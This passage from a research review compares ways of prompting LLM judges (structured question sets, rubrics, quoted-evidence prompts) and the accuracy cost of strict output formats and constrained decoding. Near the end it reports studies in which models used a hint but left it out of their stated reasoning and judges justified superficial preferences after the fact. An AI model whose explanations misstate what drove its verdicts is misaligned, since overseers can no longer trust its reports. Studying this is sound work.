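The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance, but the other two judges did significantly worse with SESSE. Leaving out ties also makes SESSE look better. If ties were broken at random, overall accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be about 92% with SESSE and 94% with free reasoning, and for Qwen about 63% and 69%.

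The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one set of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, because explicit questions about refusal made the judge check for it. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell by about a quarter, because the judge selected safety questions that did not apply.

In SESSE, the judge answers each question with only a label, so the method replaces one reasoned verdict with many answers given without reasoning. It therefore doesn't test the effect of adding structure to reasoning. Its questions are also about qualities of the whole response, and the judge doesn't mark particular words.

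*Through the Judge's Eyes* tests more closely the effect of adding structure to reasoning. The researchers had a model condense the collected reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a more detailed rubric. They gave the original and new guidelines to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with the new guidelines. For the correctness of chatbot responses, the steps alone raised it from 0.354 to 0.374, and the rubric alone raised it to 0.359. For the consistency of news summaries, the rubric accounted for nearly all of the gain.

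The source of the guidelines seems to matter. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify rubrics without human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. In the earlier study, by contrast, human ratings determined which reasoning went into the guidelines. Prescribed steps can make judges more uniform without making them right, so a comparison needs gold labels.

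The experiment closest to span marking has no such labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three prompts on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the plain prompt, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. With the second, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but the output format puts the verdict first, as in Xinran Zhang's study of claims. With the third, it writes notes on each criterion, quotes the exact spans that support them, and scores the texts using only those notes.

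Most tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right answer was a tie. Judges almost never called a tie with the plain prompt, but did so in 71% to 84% of cases with the criteria and in 82% to 94% with quoted evidence. The researchers also attached false labels about who had written each summary, then corrected the labels. After the correction, judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the plain prompt, but in only 5% to 22% with quoted evidence.

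A judge that always answered "tie" would have done even better, so this result is weaker support for quoting spans first than it looks. The tests cannot show whether the judge discriminates better or has adopted a new default label, and Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence prompt increases abstention.

A fair test for gender-neutral translation would give the same judge label-only and annotate-then-judge prompts, each with thinking on and off. If annotation helped only with thinking off, ordinary reasoning would be doing the same job. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 make this test easy to run because thinking can be switched on or off in the same model.

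### Whether strict formats impair reasoning

Annotations usually come in JSON, and a strict format could undo some of the accuracy they add. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats reduced reasoning performance by 10% to 30%. One reason is that a model may have to fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning.

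*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how requesting a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. On questions in maths, science and logic, Qwen3 32B averaged 67.1% in free text, but lost 5.8 points when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON and 8.0 points when software also blocked invalid tokens. Across the six open models, most of the loss came from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. Letting the open models reason freely first and format their answers afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

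Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that enforcement cannot hurt under certain conditions. Suppose that the prompt and the chain of thought are fixed and that the format permits the correct answer. Let p be the probability that the model would write this answer without enforcement. At each token of the answer, the permitted tokens together have some probability, and Z is the product of these probabilities. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability of the correct answer to

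p′ = p / Z

Since Z is at most 1, p′ is at least p. For example, a judge might give GENDERED a probability of 0.6, NEUTRAL 0.3 and all other text 0.1. If only the two labels are permitted, Z is 0.9 and their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The correct label's probability rises whichever label that is, but GENDERED remains twice as likely as NEUTRAL.

The proof does not cover a format that changes or prevents the reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems with a free chain of thought and 51% when its output only had to be valid JSON. It solved 10% when the interface forced it to answer through a function call, because in practice it then wrote only the function's arguments and no reasoning. Elaborate formats may reduce accuracy most in small models. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), the schema can be a substantial part of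 the task for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and can lead to a wrong answer in a valid format.

A label-only schema keeps the judge from writing out its reasoning, so part of the gain in the gender-neutral translation study may come from letting the judge write anything relevant before the label. A list of phrases is what Nguyen and colleagues call a reasoning constraint, which helps only if the steps it enforces are good.

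The safest design, at least for open models, is probably to let the judge reason freely outside the schema before it fills in the annotations and the verdict. The drawback is that the judge may have reached its verdict before it writes any annotations.

### What annotation offers at equal accuracy

Annotations are easier to check than free text, even if a reasoning judge is just as accurate without them. Code can confirm that each quoted phrase occurs in the text, and a reader can quickly see whether "his" is masculine. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument for SESSE, where a person or another model can recheck one vote without repeating the whole judgment. They also used the votes to examine cases where SESSE and free reasoning disagreed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% of these cases involved two nearly equivalent responses, so the gold label may have reflected little more than a stylistic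 preference.

A prescribed list also covers the text more systematically. A judge that reasons freely can stop at the first gendered word, which is enough for the verdict but not for an editor who has to fix them all. The annotations may also be the only detailed record that users see. *Through the Judge's Eyes* notes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show only a brief summary of their thinking.

At full depth, SESSE needs about 282 model calls for each pair, compared with one for free reasoning, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with a fifth of the questions. Listing phrases takes only one call, but the list gets longer as the text does.

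Prescribed steps also miss problems that their designer did not anticipate, such as the neutral but inaccurate translation of "actors" as "persone". Lee and colleagues report that most of SESSE's losses on reasoning and code came from questions that cannot establish whether a program runs or a derivation is correct.

Finally, a written explanation may not reflect what drove the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues cite two studies in which models, including reasoning models, used a hint to reach an answer but often left it out of their reasoning. In their own experiment, they padded one of two summaries with redundant text. With the criteria prompt, 48% to 70% of explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising detail, compared with 30% to 55% with the plain prompt and 15% to 26% with quoted evidence. Judges were also more likely to choose the padded summary with the criteria prompt than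 with the plain one. Criteria without quotation gave the judges more ways to justify a superficial preference.

Requiring quotations makes it harder for a judge to justify a verdict after the fact, but does not prevent it. A judge that has already settled on GENDERED can still look for a real phrase to support that label. Computing the verdict from the marks with a fixed rule ensures that the marks determine the label, but not that the judge chose the marks impartially. Changing the mark on "his" from M to N and checking whether the label changes is also a weaker test for a reasoning judge, because its chain of thought may still contain the original conclusion. The test would have to alter the chain of thought too, which outside researchers cannot do when the provider hides it.
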